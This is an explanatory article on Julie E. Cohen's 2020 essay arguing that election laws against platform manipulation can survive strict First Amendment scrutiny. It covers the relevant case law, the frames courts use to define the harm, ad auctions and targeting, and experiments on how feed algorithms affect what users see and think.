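# Julie E. Cohen's "Tailoring Election Regulation: The Platform Is the Frame" (2020)

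## The essay and the prediction it disputes

*Tailoring Election Regulation: The Platform Is the Frame* (2020) is an essay on American election law by Julie E. Cohen, a professor of law and technology at Georgetown University. Cohen dated the 17-page text 10 April 2020, and it appeared that spring in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, which had hosted a symposium on election integrity in February. Cohen argues that American courts need not strike down every serious law against electoral manipulation on digital platforms, even if they apply their strictest constitutional test. In Cohen's view, much depends on the frame, meaning the picture of the communication system that lawmakers and judges assume when they decide what the harm is and which remedy fits it. Cohen argues that the right frame for services such as Facebook is the platform itself.

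### Elections on platforms, 2016 to 2020

The essay's background is the 2016 US presidential election. In the months after it, a consensus grew that Russian nationals had tried to interfere through a sustained campaign of disinformation (false or misleading material spread deliberately) on social media. Judge Wilkinson recounted this in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a ruling on a Maryland law by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The companies later told Congress that Russian agents had reached 126 million Facebook users and sent more than 131,000 messages on Twitter, according to figures Bulka (2022) collected in *Algorithms and Misinformation*. These figures measure exposure and activity, and do not show that anyone voted differently.

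Yablon (2020), in *Political Advertising, Digital Platforms, and the Deficiencies of Self-Regulation*, describes the differing rules that the large platforms were writing for political advertising in late 2019, a year before the presidential election. Twitter announced in October that it would stop taking paid political advertising. Facebook exempted politicians from its normal fact-checking, which left them free to run plainly false ads. In November, Google limited the targeting of election ads to age, gender and postal code. Twitter's rule addresses paid advertising itself, and Google's addresses microtargeting, the choice of an audience from detailed personal or behavioural data. Facebook's leaves voters to judge what politicians tell them. A legislature drafting a statute faces the same choice among approaches, but a court will review its decision.

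### What a court asks about a speech law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Fourteenth Amendment extends the ban to the states. A court hearing a challenge first considers coverage, which is whether the activity counts as speech that the Constitution protects at all. A law on campaign leaflets plainly raises a First Amendment question, unlike a law on car brakes. Coverage is harder to determine for software that sorts people by their data and selects which message each of them sees.

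If the Amendment covers the activity, the court picks a level of scrutiny. The choice depends largely on whether the law is content-based, meaning it applies because of what someone says, or content-neutral, meaning it applies regardless of what anyone says. For example, a ban on political posters is content-based, while a limit on the volume of loudspeakers at night is content-neutral. In election cases, courts apply a separate test to disclosure rules.

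| Test | Typical use | What the government must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws and limits on political speech | A compelling interest, and narrow tailoring: the law restricts no more speech than that interest needs |
| Exacting scrutiny | Duties to disclose who pays for election speech | An important interest, and a substantial relation between it and the information the law demands |
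| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no burden on speech substantially greater than necessary |

A compelling interest is a public purpose of the highest importance, and governments defending election laws can usually point to one. They tend to lose on tailoring. A law can be overinclusive, restricting speech that has nothing to do with the harm, or underinclusive, leaving alone speech that does just as much harm. Underinclusiveness makes a judge wonder whether the government really cares about its stated purpose. The tests differ widely in practice. Wilkinson wrote in *McManus* that strict scrutiny is "virtually impossible to satisfy" and exacting scrutiny "merely difficult".

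### The case for the prediction

Cohen disputes what she calls the conventional wisdom that courts will quickly strike down most laws against electoral manipulation on platforms, especially laws that do more than require advertisers to disclose their spending. That prediction is based on the propositions that courts will treat the platforms' data processing as speech and will then apply strict scrutiny.

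Good legal authority supports treating data processing as speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and marketing use of pharmacy records showing what individual doctors prescribed. The majority reasoned that creating and disseminating information is speech. A platform's ranking and targeting software does something similar when it selects and delivers items. Bulka reached that conclusion about microtargeting, arguing that the algorithms purposely transmit substantive information, so a ban would probably violate the First Amendment.

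Strict scrutiny does not follow automatically, however. Bulka thought that a content-neutral statute might still regulate microtargeting. Boulton (2025), in *Antitrust enforcement and protected speech*, a primer by a legal fellow at the advocacy group TechFreedom, draws on the Supreme Court's later decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* to argue that government rules on how platforms organize or present speech are content-based, and often viewpoint-based, and so face strict scrutiny. This is an advocate's reading, published five years after Cohen's essay, but it makes the same prediction. Strict scrutiny is also more likely for election laws than for general platform laws, because a statute that applies only to campaign messages has to identify them by their subject, which makes it content-based.

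Political speech gets the most protection of any kind of speech. The leading modern case is *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a 90-minute documentary attacking Hillary Clinton, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, and wanted to offer it free through cable video-on-demand. Federal law barred corporations and unions from spending their general funds on broadcast, cable or satellite messages that named a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary. The Court held, 5–4, that laws burdening political speech must pass strict scrutiny, and that both this ban and the wider ban on independent corporate spending for or against candidates failed it.

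Two parts of the reasoning bear on platforms. The government had relied on an earlier decision that let legislatures counter the distorting effect of great corporate wealth on political debate. The majority overruled that decision, so a state that now defends a platform law by saying that some actors have too much influence over public discussion is making an argument the Court has already rejected. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, also declined to draw constitutional lines "based on the particular media or technology" that carries political speech, partly because technology changes too fast. That remark is unhelpful to anyone who wants courts to reason from the design of platforms, but it does not settle whether a legislature may respond to harms peculiar to one medium, because Kennedy was rejecting a request for more lenient treatment of video-on-demand.

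In the same decision, eight Justices upheld the rules that required Citizens United to put disclaimers on its ads and disclose who had paid for them, because such rules inform voters and don't prevent anyone from speaking. The Court did not decide whether limiting foreign influence on American politics is a compelling interest. It found the spending ban too broad for that purpose anyway, because the ban also covered domestic corporations.

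Disclosure therefore looked like the safe course for a state that wanted to respond to the 2016 election, and Maryland chose it. In May 2018 the legislature extended its campaign finance law to "online platforms", which covered websites, apps, social networks and search engines that had at least 100,000 monthly users and accepted money for political ads. Within 48 hours of a sale, the platform had to post the price and the identities of the buyer and the people who controlled the buyer, and leave the notice up until a year after the election. It also had to keep records for state inspection, including an approximate description of the audience the ad reached or targeted. The *Washington Post* and other news publishers sued. A federal district judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked enforcement against them, and the Fourth Circuit affirmed on 6 December 2019.

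Wilkinson's opinion shows how even a disclosure law can fail. The Maryland law singled out campaign speech and made publishers print statements they had not chosen to print. It also put the duty on the host of the ad instead of the buyer, which Wilkinson thought changed the law's effect. A campaign will put up with paperwork to get its message out because it wants to win, but a website that sells space for revenue can drop political ads if they cost more to carry than other ads. Google had already stopped taking political ads in Maryland.

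All this supports the prediction, but the holding is too narrow to confirm it. The court declined to choose between strict and exacting scrutiny because the law failed even exacting scrutiny, the easier test to pass. Wilkinson wrote that always applying strict scrutiny would be "an attempt to script the future" when nobody could foresee the next threat to elections. The ruling covered only these news publishers, and the judges expressly left open the wider questions about social media.

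The law failed because it fit the problem poorly. Maryland conceded that Russian influence had worked mainly through unpaid posts, which the law did not cover. Most of the few foreign ads that reached Maryland voters stirred up feeling about race or gun rights without urging a vote for anyone, so they fell outside the statutory definition too. The state could not identify one foreign-sourced political ad on a news site, yet the law bound *The Cecil Whig*, a local paper, exactly as it bound Facebook. A legislature that had started from the way the interference worked would have written a different law, which gives Cohen's approach some support. But Maryland left unpaid posts alone because it doubted that the Constitution let it regulate what anonymous people write online. A law that fit the problem better might therefore have regulated more protected speech.

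### A restriction that survived

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) shows that strict scrutiny is not always fatal to a speech restriction. Lanell Williams-Yulee, a candidate for a county judgeship in Florida, mailed voters a letter asking for contributions of $25 to $500 and posted it on her website. Florida forbids judicial candidates to ask for campaign money in person or in writing, though their committees may ask for it. The state's supreme court reprimanded her, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sanction five to four. Chief Justice Roberts found a compelling interest in public confidence in the courts and called this one of the rare cases in which a speech restriction withstands strict scrutiny.

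Williams-Yulee had argued that Florida's rule was poorly tailored because it restricted both too little and too much. She said it restricted too little because committees could solicit the same donors and candidates could write them thank-you notes, and too much because nobody would think a judge corrupt for sending a mass mailing. Roberts replied that a state "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop" and that tailoring has to be narrow, not perfect. Maryland's law was also partial, but it lost in court. The difference seems to be that Florida banned the conduct it thought most damaging and left milder forms alone, while Maryland regulated a minor part of the problem and missed the main part.

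The decision may not help anyone else much. Justice Ginsburg joined the part of the opinion that found strict scrutiny satisfied, but not the part that made it the required test, so the Court effectively has no holding on the standard, as the Judicial Ethics Forum (2015) pointed out. Roberts also rested much of the argument on the difference between judges, who must not favour their supporters, and politicians, who may. He wrote that precedents about political elections had "little bearing" on the case, and by the same reasoning the case has little bearing on political elections. Howe, reporting on the decision for SCOTUSblog in *In Plain English*, told supporters of campaign-finance regulation not to expect many more victories unless the Court's membership changed.

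Critics also complained that the Court reached its result by applying strict scrutiny too leniently. Justice Alito, dissenting, called the rule "about as narrowly tailored as a burlap bag". A 2017 comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, *Williams-Yulee and the Anomaly of Campaign Finance Law*, largely agreed and raised the concern that the relaxed test would spread to other areas of law. It counted the rule as only the third law the Court had ever upheld under strict scrutiny in a free-speech case. One of the other two, upheld in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), was also about elections and let a state keep campaigners away from the entrance to polling places. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes a growing set of content-based laws that have passed a test once thought impossible to survive. Still, three is a small number, and both election rules restricted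 very little speech. The prediction that strict scrutiny is fatal has been right nearly every time, but it is not a rule of law.

### What Cohen contests

Cohen remarks that one might doubt whether the data-driven activities behind electoral manipulation should count as protected speech, but she notes that the Supreme Court seems poised to say they do and sets the question of coverage aside. She thereby gives up the easiest way to uphold a platform law, since a law that touches no protected speech faces no First Amendment scrutiny. But readers who fully accept the conventional view of coverage can still follow the rest of her argument.

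She also grants that laws against electoral manipulation raise serious and legitimate concerns about censorship and about chilling effects, in which people who could lawfully speak stay silent for fear of a penalty. But she disputes the claim that such laws must fail under strict scrutiny. To apply the test, a judge has to decide whether the law responds to the harm the government alleges and whether it fits the interest the government asserts. The statute alone can't settle either question, because both depend on how the judge thinks the harm comes about. Cohen argues that the three frames courts and legislators usually use to explain the harm are poorly suited to platforms.

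## Three familiar frames and the platform frame

Cohen rejects the frames of the distribution bottleneck, the rational listener and the intentional facilitator. Her general objection is that platforms create different incentives and fail in different ways from the media that lawyers are used to. Some Supreme Court cases illustrate the three frames well, though the choice and analysis of cases are not Cohen's.

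### Why the frame affects tailoring

Suppose a state forbids platforms to target campaign ads by inferred personality. Under strict scrutiny, a judge who thinks the harm is false statements will find this law poorly tailored, because it restricts honest ads and leaves untargeted lies alone. Under the same test, a judge who thinks the harm is showing each group of voters a message that nobody else can see and challenge will find it fairly well tailored.

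Something similar happened in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), which Grimmelmann (2025) discusses at length in *Listeners' Choices Online*. Some picture and sound from sexually explicit cable channels was leaking into homes that had not subscribed to them. Congress required cable operators to scramble or block these channels completely, or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The Court struck the rule down because another section of the same Act already let any household have a channel blocked on request. This narrower remedy was good enough if the problem was an unwanted signal in a particular home, but it would have looked much weaker to a judge who thought the problem was the leak itself.

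### The distribution bottleneck

If only a few channels exist, whoever controls them controls what the public can hear. The harm is that some speakers or points of view are excluded, and the natural remedy is to require the channels to carry more of them. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court relied on the scarcity of airwaves to uphold the Fairness Doctrine, which required licensed broadcasters to present differing views on controversial public issues. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court refused to extend that reasoning to newspapers.

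If the problem is scarcity, the internet seems to solve it. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court said that the internet could "hardly be considered a 'scarce' expressive commodity", since anyone with a phone line could become a town crier. Trouillard (2024), in *The Myth of Scarcity in the Broadcasting Sector*, blames this contrast with broadcasting for the belief that any regulation of platforms must be unconstitutional. She argues that scarcity never fully explained broadcast regulation, because all media are scarce to some degree and the law itself had helped create the broadcasters' oligopoly by granting privileges to a few companies. In her view, the state could therefore ask broadcasters for public service in return, and could ask the same of platforms, which also have legal privileges.

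Trouillard's argument would make platforms easier to regulate, but a duty to carry all speakers is a poor answer to electoral manipulation. The Russian accounts of 2016 already had access to Facebook, and such a duty would, if anything, have made them harder to remove.

Cohen (2023), in *Infrastructuring the Digital Public Sphere*, complains more broadly that American legal writing about online speech keeps returning to who owns the means of communication and who controls each item of content. She compares platforms to toll roads, where booths that make every car stop produce very different traffic from sensors that charge drivers at full speed. By the same logic, selling the road would not change the traffic.

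A defender of the bottleneck frame could reply that attention is now scarce and that a few companies' feeds control access to it. Grimmelmann agrees that attention has replaced bandwidth as the main constraint, but he points out that a feed has no neutral order for a regulator to enforce, and that moving one speaker up means moving another down. With the updated frame, regulators can identify who has power over speech, but they don't have a workable remedy.

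### The rational listener

American free-speech law usually assumes an audience that can weigh what it hears and reject what is false. Lidsky (2010), in *Nobody's Fools*, calls this rational audience a First Amendment ideal. A legislature that shares the assumption will give voters more information, such as who paid for an ad, and let them judge. The disclosure rules that the Court upheld in *Citizens United* were based on this reasoning.

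The First Amendment also protects a good deal of lying. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming military honours. Justice Kennedy reasoned in his plurality opinion that true speech could answer the lie. Six Justices accepted that the First Amendment protects intentional lies, and Sellers writes in *Legislating Against Lying in Campaigns and Elections* that this left existing laws against false campaign speech "extraordinarily vulnerable".

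True speech can correct a lie only if it reaches the people who heard the lie. On a platform, an opponent who never sees a targeted message can't rebut it, and the people who did see it may never see the rebuttal. As for disclosure, Cohen doubted in 2023 that the public would understand the information from proposed transparency laws or act differently because of it. She drew on privacy law as a precedent, since people who say they value privacy often fail to protect it when a website offers them the choice.

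Even a perfectly rational voter has to take some facts on trust, since no voter can personally recount the ballots. Shanor (2025), a legal scholar at the Wharton School, argues that knowing lies about election outcomes are constitutionally exceptional when listeners depend on speakers for the truth. This argument would justify an exception for a small class of lies. Cohen objects more broadly to the idea that listeners meet messages in the open and judge them one by one.

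### The intentional facilitator

Law often holds people responsible for helping others do wrong, provided they meant to help. The intent requirement matters a great deal for speech. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), a defendant who had swindled noncitizens with false promises of citizenship challenged a federal law against encouraging or inducing illegal immigration as far too broad. The Court upheld the law by reading it to cover only intentional solicitation or facilitation of certain unlawful acts. A lawmaker who thinks in these terms will punish operators who knowingly help a fraud and leave other operators alone.

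Platforms seldom fit that description. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that social media companies had aided the group by carrying and recommending its material. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Brookings' *The Long Reach of Taamneh* notes that the opinion emphasizes the platforms' "passivity" throughout. Both rulings came after Cohen's essay, but they show how much the outcome of a case depends on finding someone who meant harm.

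In *A Systems Approach to Cheap Speech* (2022), Cohen wrote that platform systems "were not designed for the principal purpose of undermining democratic governance", but that their design invites and amplifies disinformation campaigns. Anyone who judges the company by its intent will therefore usually clear it. The essay also criticises treating content moderation, the review of individual posts, as the central issue, because this directs attention to what happens after a post is up.

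Still, the intent requirement is worth keeping for a good reason, because a company liable for harm it did not intend will protect itself by removing anything risky, including lawful speech. Cohen's approach avoids this only if the rules govern the system's design without making the company liable for particular posts.

### What Cohen means by a platform

The 2020 essay defines a platform as an information intermediary that uses "data-driven, algorithmic methods and standardized, modular interconnection protocols" to enable networked interactions and transactions among its users.

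An *information intermediary* carries information between other parties. A news site may act as one in its comment section, but not when it publishes its own reporting.

A platform differs from older intermediaries in its *data-driven, algorithmic methods*. A telephone company connects the caller to the number dialled, whereas a social network uses its data about users to decide which of many available items each of them sees.

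*Standardized, modular interconnection protocols* are ready-made technical links that let outside businesses connect to a platform. One example in Cohen's 2023 essay is the software developer kit, a package of code that a platform gives to makers of other apps. The kit saves them work and lets their customers log in with an existing account. It also collects data about those customers, sends it to the platform and brings back content chosen using that data, so the platform extends well beyond its own website.

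The *users* include advertisers and app developers as well as the people reading a feed. Each group sees a different side of the system, and Cohen stressed in 2023 that the connections between these sides give online communication its distinctive patterns. An advertiser's choices affect what a reader sees, and the reader's reactions become data for the next advertisement. Cohen argued in 2017 that platforms replace markets rather than entering or expanding them.

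The definition does not depend on what anyone says or on the operator's size or intentions. This is useful to a legislature that wants a content-neutral law, but it also makes the definition very broad. A shopping site or a taxi app would probably meet it, so a court could not identify which platforms threaten an election from the definition alone and would have to look at the harm.

### The interests at stake

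Cohen's keywords for the essay include manipulation, autonomy, factionalism and authoritarianism. The later essays suggest how these ideas connect, which the keywords alone do not show.

Manipulation and autonomy concern the individual. A person who acts on a message chosen to exploit a known weakness makes a decision, but not quite freely. Cohen gave a commercial parallel in 2023, when she wrote that predictive targeting helps swindlers find likely victims when and where they are most vulnerable.

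Factionalism and authoritarianism concern everyone. In 2023 Cohen borrowed the term "common knowledge attack" from Henry Farrell and Bruce Schneier to describe a campaign that undermines the facts and democratic principles that all sides normally accept. People can hold an election while disagreeing about taxes, but not easily while disagreeing about whether the votes are counted honestly.

This difference affects tailoring. If manipulation harms only the person manipulated, a court can say, as in *Playboy*, that a remedy each household may request is narrower than a general rule. But a voter who blocks every misleading ad still lives under the government that other people elect. Collective harms therefore give the state a better argument for regulating the system as a whole. They are also riskier to assert in court, because a state that says its citizens have become too factional may seem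 to be objecting to their opinions.

### A false notice about polling places

The frames are easiest to compare when applied to a single case. Shortly before the 2016 election, images appeared on Twitter telling Democrats that they could vote by text message, which no state allows. *Amplify the Party, Suppress the Opposition* (2020) describes how closely they imitated real Clinton campaign material. Some were in Spanish, and others showed a Black woman holding an "African Americans for Hillary" poster. Many carried the line "Paid for by Hillary for President 2016", copying the disclosure that was supposed to help voters judge the source.

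Such targeting continued after 2016. Overton (2020), in written testimony to Congress, reported that Facebook and Twitter had removed a Russian-backed network, run from Ghana and Nigeria, that targeted Black communities in the United States. A student note, *The Pernicious Problem of Platform-Enabled Voter Intimidation* (2020), treats false information about voting requirements as a modern successor to the open intimidation of earlier periods.

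Suppose a paid notice on a social network says that a polling place has moved. The buyer aims it at a few neighbourhoods that vote heavily for one party. Some residents believe it and share it with friends to be helpful. Their clicks and comments lead the platform's software to show it to more people.

| Frame | What stands out | What drops out of view | Law that looks well fitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
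| Distribution bottleneck | Very little, since the county can post a correction | Whether the correction reaches the same voters | A right of reply for the county |
| Rational listener | A false statement that voters could check | The narrow audience, and the trust people place in friends | Naming the buyer; more official information |
| Intentional facilitator | A buyer who means to deceive | Innocent sharers, and software that spreads the notice without anyone's intent | Penalties for the buyer and for knowing helpers |
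| Platform | The tools that chose the audience and then widened it | The buyer's personal guilt, and honest uses of the same tools | Limits on targeting or amplification, whatever the message |

Only the platform frame accounts for both the paid stage and the unpaid one. Maryland's law covered paid ads, so it would not have applied to anything that happened after the first residents shared the notice. But the other frames remain useful. A law against fraud is the obvious way to punish the buyer. And if the polling place really had moved, the county clerk would want to reach the same neighbourhoods quickly and cheaply, and a general limit on targeting would make that harder.

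The example is also easier than most. A polling place has a correct address, so a court can identify the lie without taking sides in politics. The Supreme Court has not directly decided whether states may regulate election lies, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *First Amendment Limits on State Laws Targeting Election Misinformation, Part III*. But in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Court said it had no doubt that states could ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures. Laws against false notices would not cover the Russian ads about race and gun rights in the Maryland case. The platform frame is most distinctive for ads like these, but regulating them would also interfere with the most strongly protected speech.

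### Listeners' control as an alternative

Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, also wants courts to look at how intermediaries work, but he judges them by how much control they give listeners over the speech they receive. *Pluralism and Listeners' Choices Online* (2025), a comment from the same symposium, summarizes the aim as matching willing speakers with willing listeners. Grimmelmann does not discuss Cohen's essay, but he reaches a different conclusion about ranking and recommendation.

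Grimmelmann separates four functions. Broadcast sends one message to a large audience. Delivery, as in email, takes a message to a person the speaker has picked. Hosting stores material for anyone who asks for it, and selection recommends what to read or watch. One company may do several of these. YouTube, for example, hosts videos and recommends some of them. He thinks the government may often require delivery and hosting services to carry all speakers, but should mostly leave selection alone, because listeners need help choosing among far more items than they could look at, and a government that dictates the ranking takes the choice away from them.

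He allows some exceptions. The law could make a platform offer a chronological feed as an option, or let outside companies compete to rank its posts. The law could also act against disloyalty, meaning that a service shows people something other than its best guess at what they would find relevant.

The false polling notice would also fare badly under this approach. It resembles delivery because it is a paid message to chosen recipients, and Grimmelmann accepts laws that make senders identify themselves accurately, such as the federal ban on faking caller ID to defraud. He also recognises that people who don't know what a message contains may choose to hear things they would otherwise have avoided, and no voter wants to be given the wrong address for their polling place.

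Grimmelmann and Cohen would disagree about a limit on amplification. Grimmelmann notes that people stay longer and engage more when a platform ranks their feed, and he calls this "a legitimate user preference". Cohen wrote in 2023 that the order of a feed depends partly on what users ask for and partly on the platform's own need for engagement. If engagement is a poor guide to what people want, a platform that pursues it may be disloyal by Grimmelmann's own standard. The company would presumably answer that engagement is its best guess at relevance.

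Better evidence about users' wishes might narrow that disagreement but would not settle the question of factionalism. Grimmelmann concedes that someone who values free speech for the sake of democratic self-government might worry about like-minded listeners shutting themselves off together, and that answering this worry by appealing to listeners' choice would assume the point in dispute. In a 2023 essay, Cohen calls user choice "wildly unlikely" to interrupt disinformation that many communities seek out and work to spread. More control over their feeds could bring those communities more of it. To justify a limit in such cases, Cohen would have to persuade a court that the public's interest in a working democracy can outweigh the wishes of both speaker and listener.

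## Targeting and amplification: Cohen's account and the evidence

That argument also depends on a causal claim, that platform design leads voters to see and believe falsehoods they otherwise would not. If it doesn't, a law about design would burden speech without any benefit. Cohen explained how she thinks platform design causes harm in her essays of 2022 and 2023, and researchers have since published several large experiments that test parts of her account. There is strong evidence that ranking changes what people see, mixed evidence on whether it changes what they think, and little evidence on whether it changes how they vote.

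### Choosing the audience

The process starts with data. Platforms record what their users click, watch and share, and whom they share it with. They also collect data through other companies' apps, many of which include a Google or Apple map that can track the user's location continuously. Political campaigns gather their own data from website registrations, campaign apps and requests for event tickets.

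An advertiser then uses the platform's advertising dashboard to pick an audience by category and keyword, or to upload a profile of people it already knows about. The platform's software starts from this information and searches for the users most likely to engage, meaning to click, comment, share or keep watching. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also lets advertisers submit slightly different versions of an ad and tests which version works best on which users.

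Advertisers have always chosen audiences by age or neighbourhood, but Cohen is more worried about choosing them by behaviour. In *A Systems Approach to Cheap Speech*, she describes a campaign with a database of voters who lean conservative on education. It could advertise to demographically similar people, or send its most inflammatory wording to people whose browsing shows a strong interest in parental control of schools. Someone running a disinformation campaign can also target by behaviour, for example by promoting anti-vaccine videos to people who already look at conspiracy material.

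### The auction

Several advertisers usually want to reach the same person, so the platform holds an automated auction. Cohen describes the auction as both picking a winner and training the software to give better placements to ads that produce more engagement. Cohen said in 2023 that an advertiser can get a good placement by spending money, supplying customer data, or writing ad copy that users will share quickly.

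A simplified example, with an invented formula and numbers, shows how a low bid can win. Suppose the platform multiplies each advertiser's bid per engagement by the predicted chance that this user will engage, and shows the ad with the higher result.

| Ad | Bid per engagement | Predicted engagement | Expected revenue per 1,000 showings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| County notice on how to register | $2.00 | 1% | $20 |
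| Claim that the other party is rigging the vote | $0.80 | 4% | $32 |

The second ad wins with less than half the bid. If 5% of the people who see it then engage, the software will raise its prediction, and the advertiser can cut its bid to $0.50 and still win, since 1,000 showings would be worth $25. Real auctions may also depend on other factors. Cohen complains that the dashboards don't show advertisers how the platform sets prices.

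This formula does not favour lies as such. A notice about a changed polling place would win if enough residents clicked on it. So the auction helps disinformation only if divisive falsehoods tend to get more engagement than the messages they compete with.

### Unpaid posts and resharing

Platforms rank unpaid posts with much the same aim, promoting those that past data suggest people will react to and share. Cohen wrote in 2022 that outrage draws these responses effectively, especially when it appeals to partisan extremes.

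Paid targeting and unpaid sharing reinforce each other, as with the false polling notice. Sharing costs the advertiser nothing, and it gives the platform more data about who listens to whom, which improves its later recommendations. A disinformation campaign can therefore spread widely on a small budget, and some campaigns buy no ads. Their operators don't need to know the platform's secret ranking formula, because they can test their own posts for engagement and keep whatever works.

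A share is a poor sign that someone valued an article, or even read it. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed over 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 that contained links. Users had not clicked on about 75% of the links they forwarded. Politically extreme articles, and articles that matched the user's own politics, got more of these shares without clicks. This weakens the defence that platforms that rank by engagement simply give people what they want.

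### Why Cohen thinks moderation comes too late

Cohen agrees with the legal scholar evelyn douek that companies can't make content moderation work like a court, because the number of posts forces them to rely on automated tools. Her more basic objection is that removing a post leaves in place the auction and the ranking system that helped it spread, and they will help the next one too. She calls these systems "mechanisms for content immoderation". She also cites Facebook's XCheck program, which let some high-profile accounts break the company's content rules because of the engagement they generated.

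Moderation and design overlap more than this suggests. Cohen's list of moderation methods includes filters that stop a post during upload and penalties that push it down the feed. A company that pushes down a whole class of posts has changed its ranking system. Facebook did this in 2020, and the results are some of the best evidence about what ranking does.

### Effects on what people see

During the 2020 election, Meta and a group of academics ran experiments on users who had agreed to take part. The academics had the final say over the analysis and text. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan, compared users who got a chronological feed (newest posts first) for three months with users who kept the usual algorithmic feed. The sample was about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according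 to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

The chronological feed was less engaging, and people spent much less time on it. The Center for Social Media and Politics reported in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) that uncivil posts in the Facebook feed fell by 43%, while posts from untrustworthy sources, normally 2.6% of the feed, rose by 68.8%. On these figures, Facebook's algorithm was promoting uncivil posts, as Cohen would expect, but holding back posts from untrustworthy sources, which she would not expect.

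The second finding may not describe Facebook's normal algorithm. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithmic feed around this time to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The comparison group therefore saw a feed with unusually strong safeguards. In a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views dropped by about 24% after the election. The original study had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so the emergency measures could explain a good part of the gap. Exactly how much is unclear, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and their dates only partly overlap.

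This criticism supports a different claim Cohen made in 2022, that platforms can dampen viral spread if they choose to or the law requires it. Facebook's emergency changes seem to have done that without anyone reviewing individual posts.

The same team tested resharing in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) by removing all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of a random group of consenting US users for three months. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, and political news fell by more than half. Participants also knew less about the news afterward, because reshares had been bringing them a lot of reliable reporting too. A law that simply suppressed resharing would also leave people knowing less about the news.

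For X, formerly Twitter, the most detailed evidence comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They worked without the company's help in the summer of 2023, and several hundred of their participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists. It also increased conservative posts by about 20% and liberal posts by 3%. These figures fit Cohen's picture of a system that selects for engagement, although posts from entertainment accounts increased the most.

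### Effects on what people think

The 2020 experiments greatly changed what users saw but found almost no change in their opinions. Neither the chronological feed nor the removal of reshares significantly affected polarization. A third experiment reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, which supplied just over half of what the median Facebook user saw, and it didn't measurably change attitudes either. The project's leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why. They suggested that three months may be too short, that people had already used these platforms for many years, or that users also get information elsewhere.

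Gauthier and colleagues have since found some support for the second explanation. They paid 4,965 active US users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

Switching off the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes, as on Facebook, but switching it on moved opinion in a conservative direction. Participants who switched it on were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Party allegiance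 and polarization did not change.

The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists. They would keep seeing posts from these accounts in a chronological feed. An experiment that turns the algorithm off after years of use will miss any influence of this kind. However, the sample included only about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves, and they may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

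So ranking can affect political opinion, at least on one platform in one year. But Gauthier and colleagues found a tilt towards one side, which seems to fit the older worry about who controls the channel better than it fits Cohen's account of factionalism and the loss of shared facts.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; published in *Science* in 2025) studied something closer to Cohen's concern in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In July and August 2024, they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X, and reordered their feeds with a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and marked the post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Participants saw their usual feeds for three days. For the next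 week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more hostile posts to other participants' feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts made them about 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and seeing more made them about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to roughly three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The 95% confidence intervals run from almost zero to more than four degrees, so the true effects may be much smaller or larger. Nobody knows how long the effects lasted, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment. The sample was two-thirds Democratic and included only people who used X on a computer and saw at least some political content.

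One result fits poorly with Cohen's account. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Demoting the hostile posts also had no significant effect on how much people used X. If that holds generally, hostility spreads because politics is engaging, not because the ranking favors outrage over calmer politics. Companies could then cut hostile content without losing much business, which would make the problem easier to fix than Cohen suggests. She wrote in 2022 that their business model gives them little incentive to try. But this was a secondary analysis of a fairly small sample, and a small difference in engagement could matter a great deal to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

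### Effects on votes

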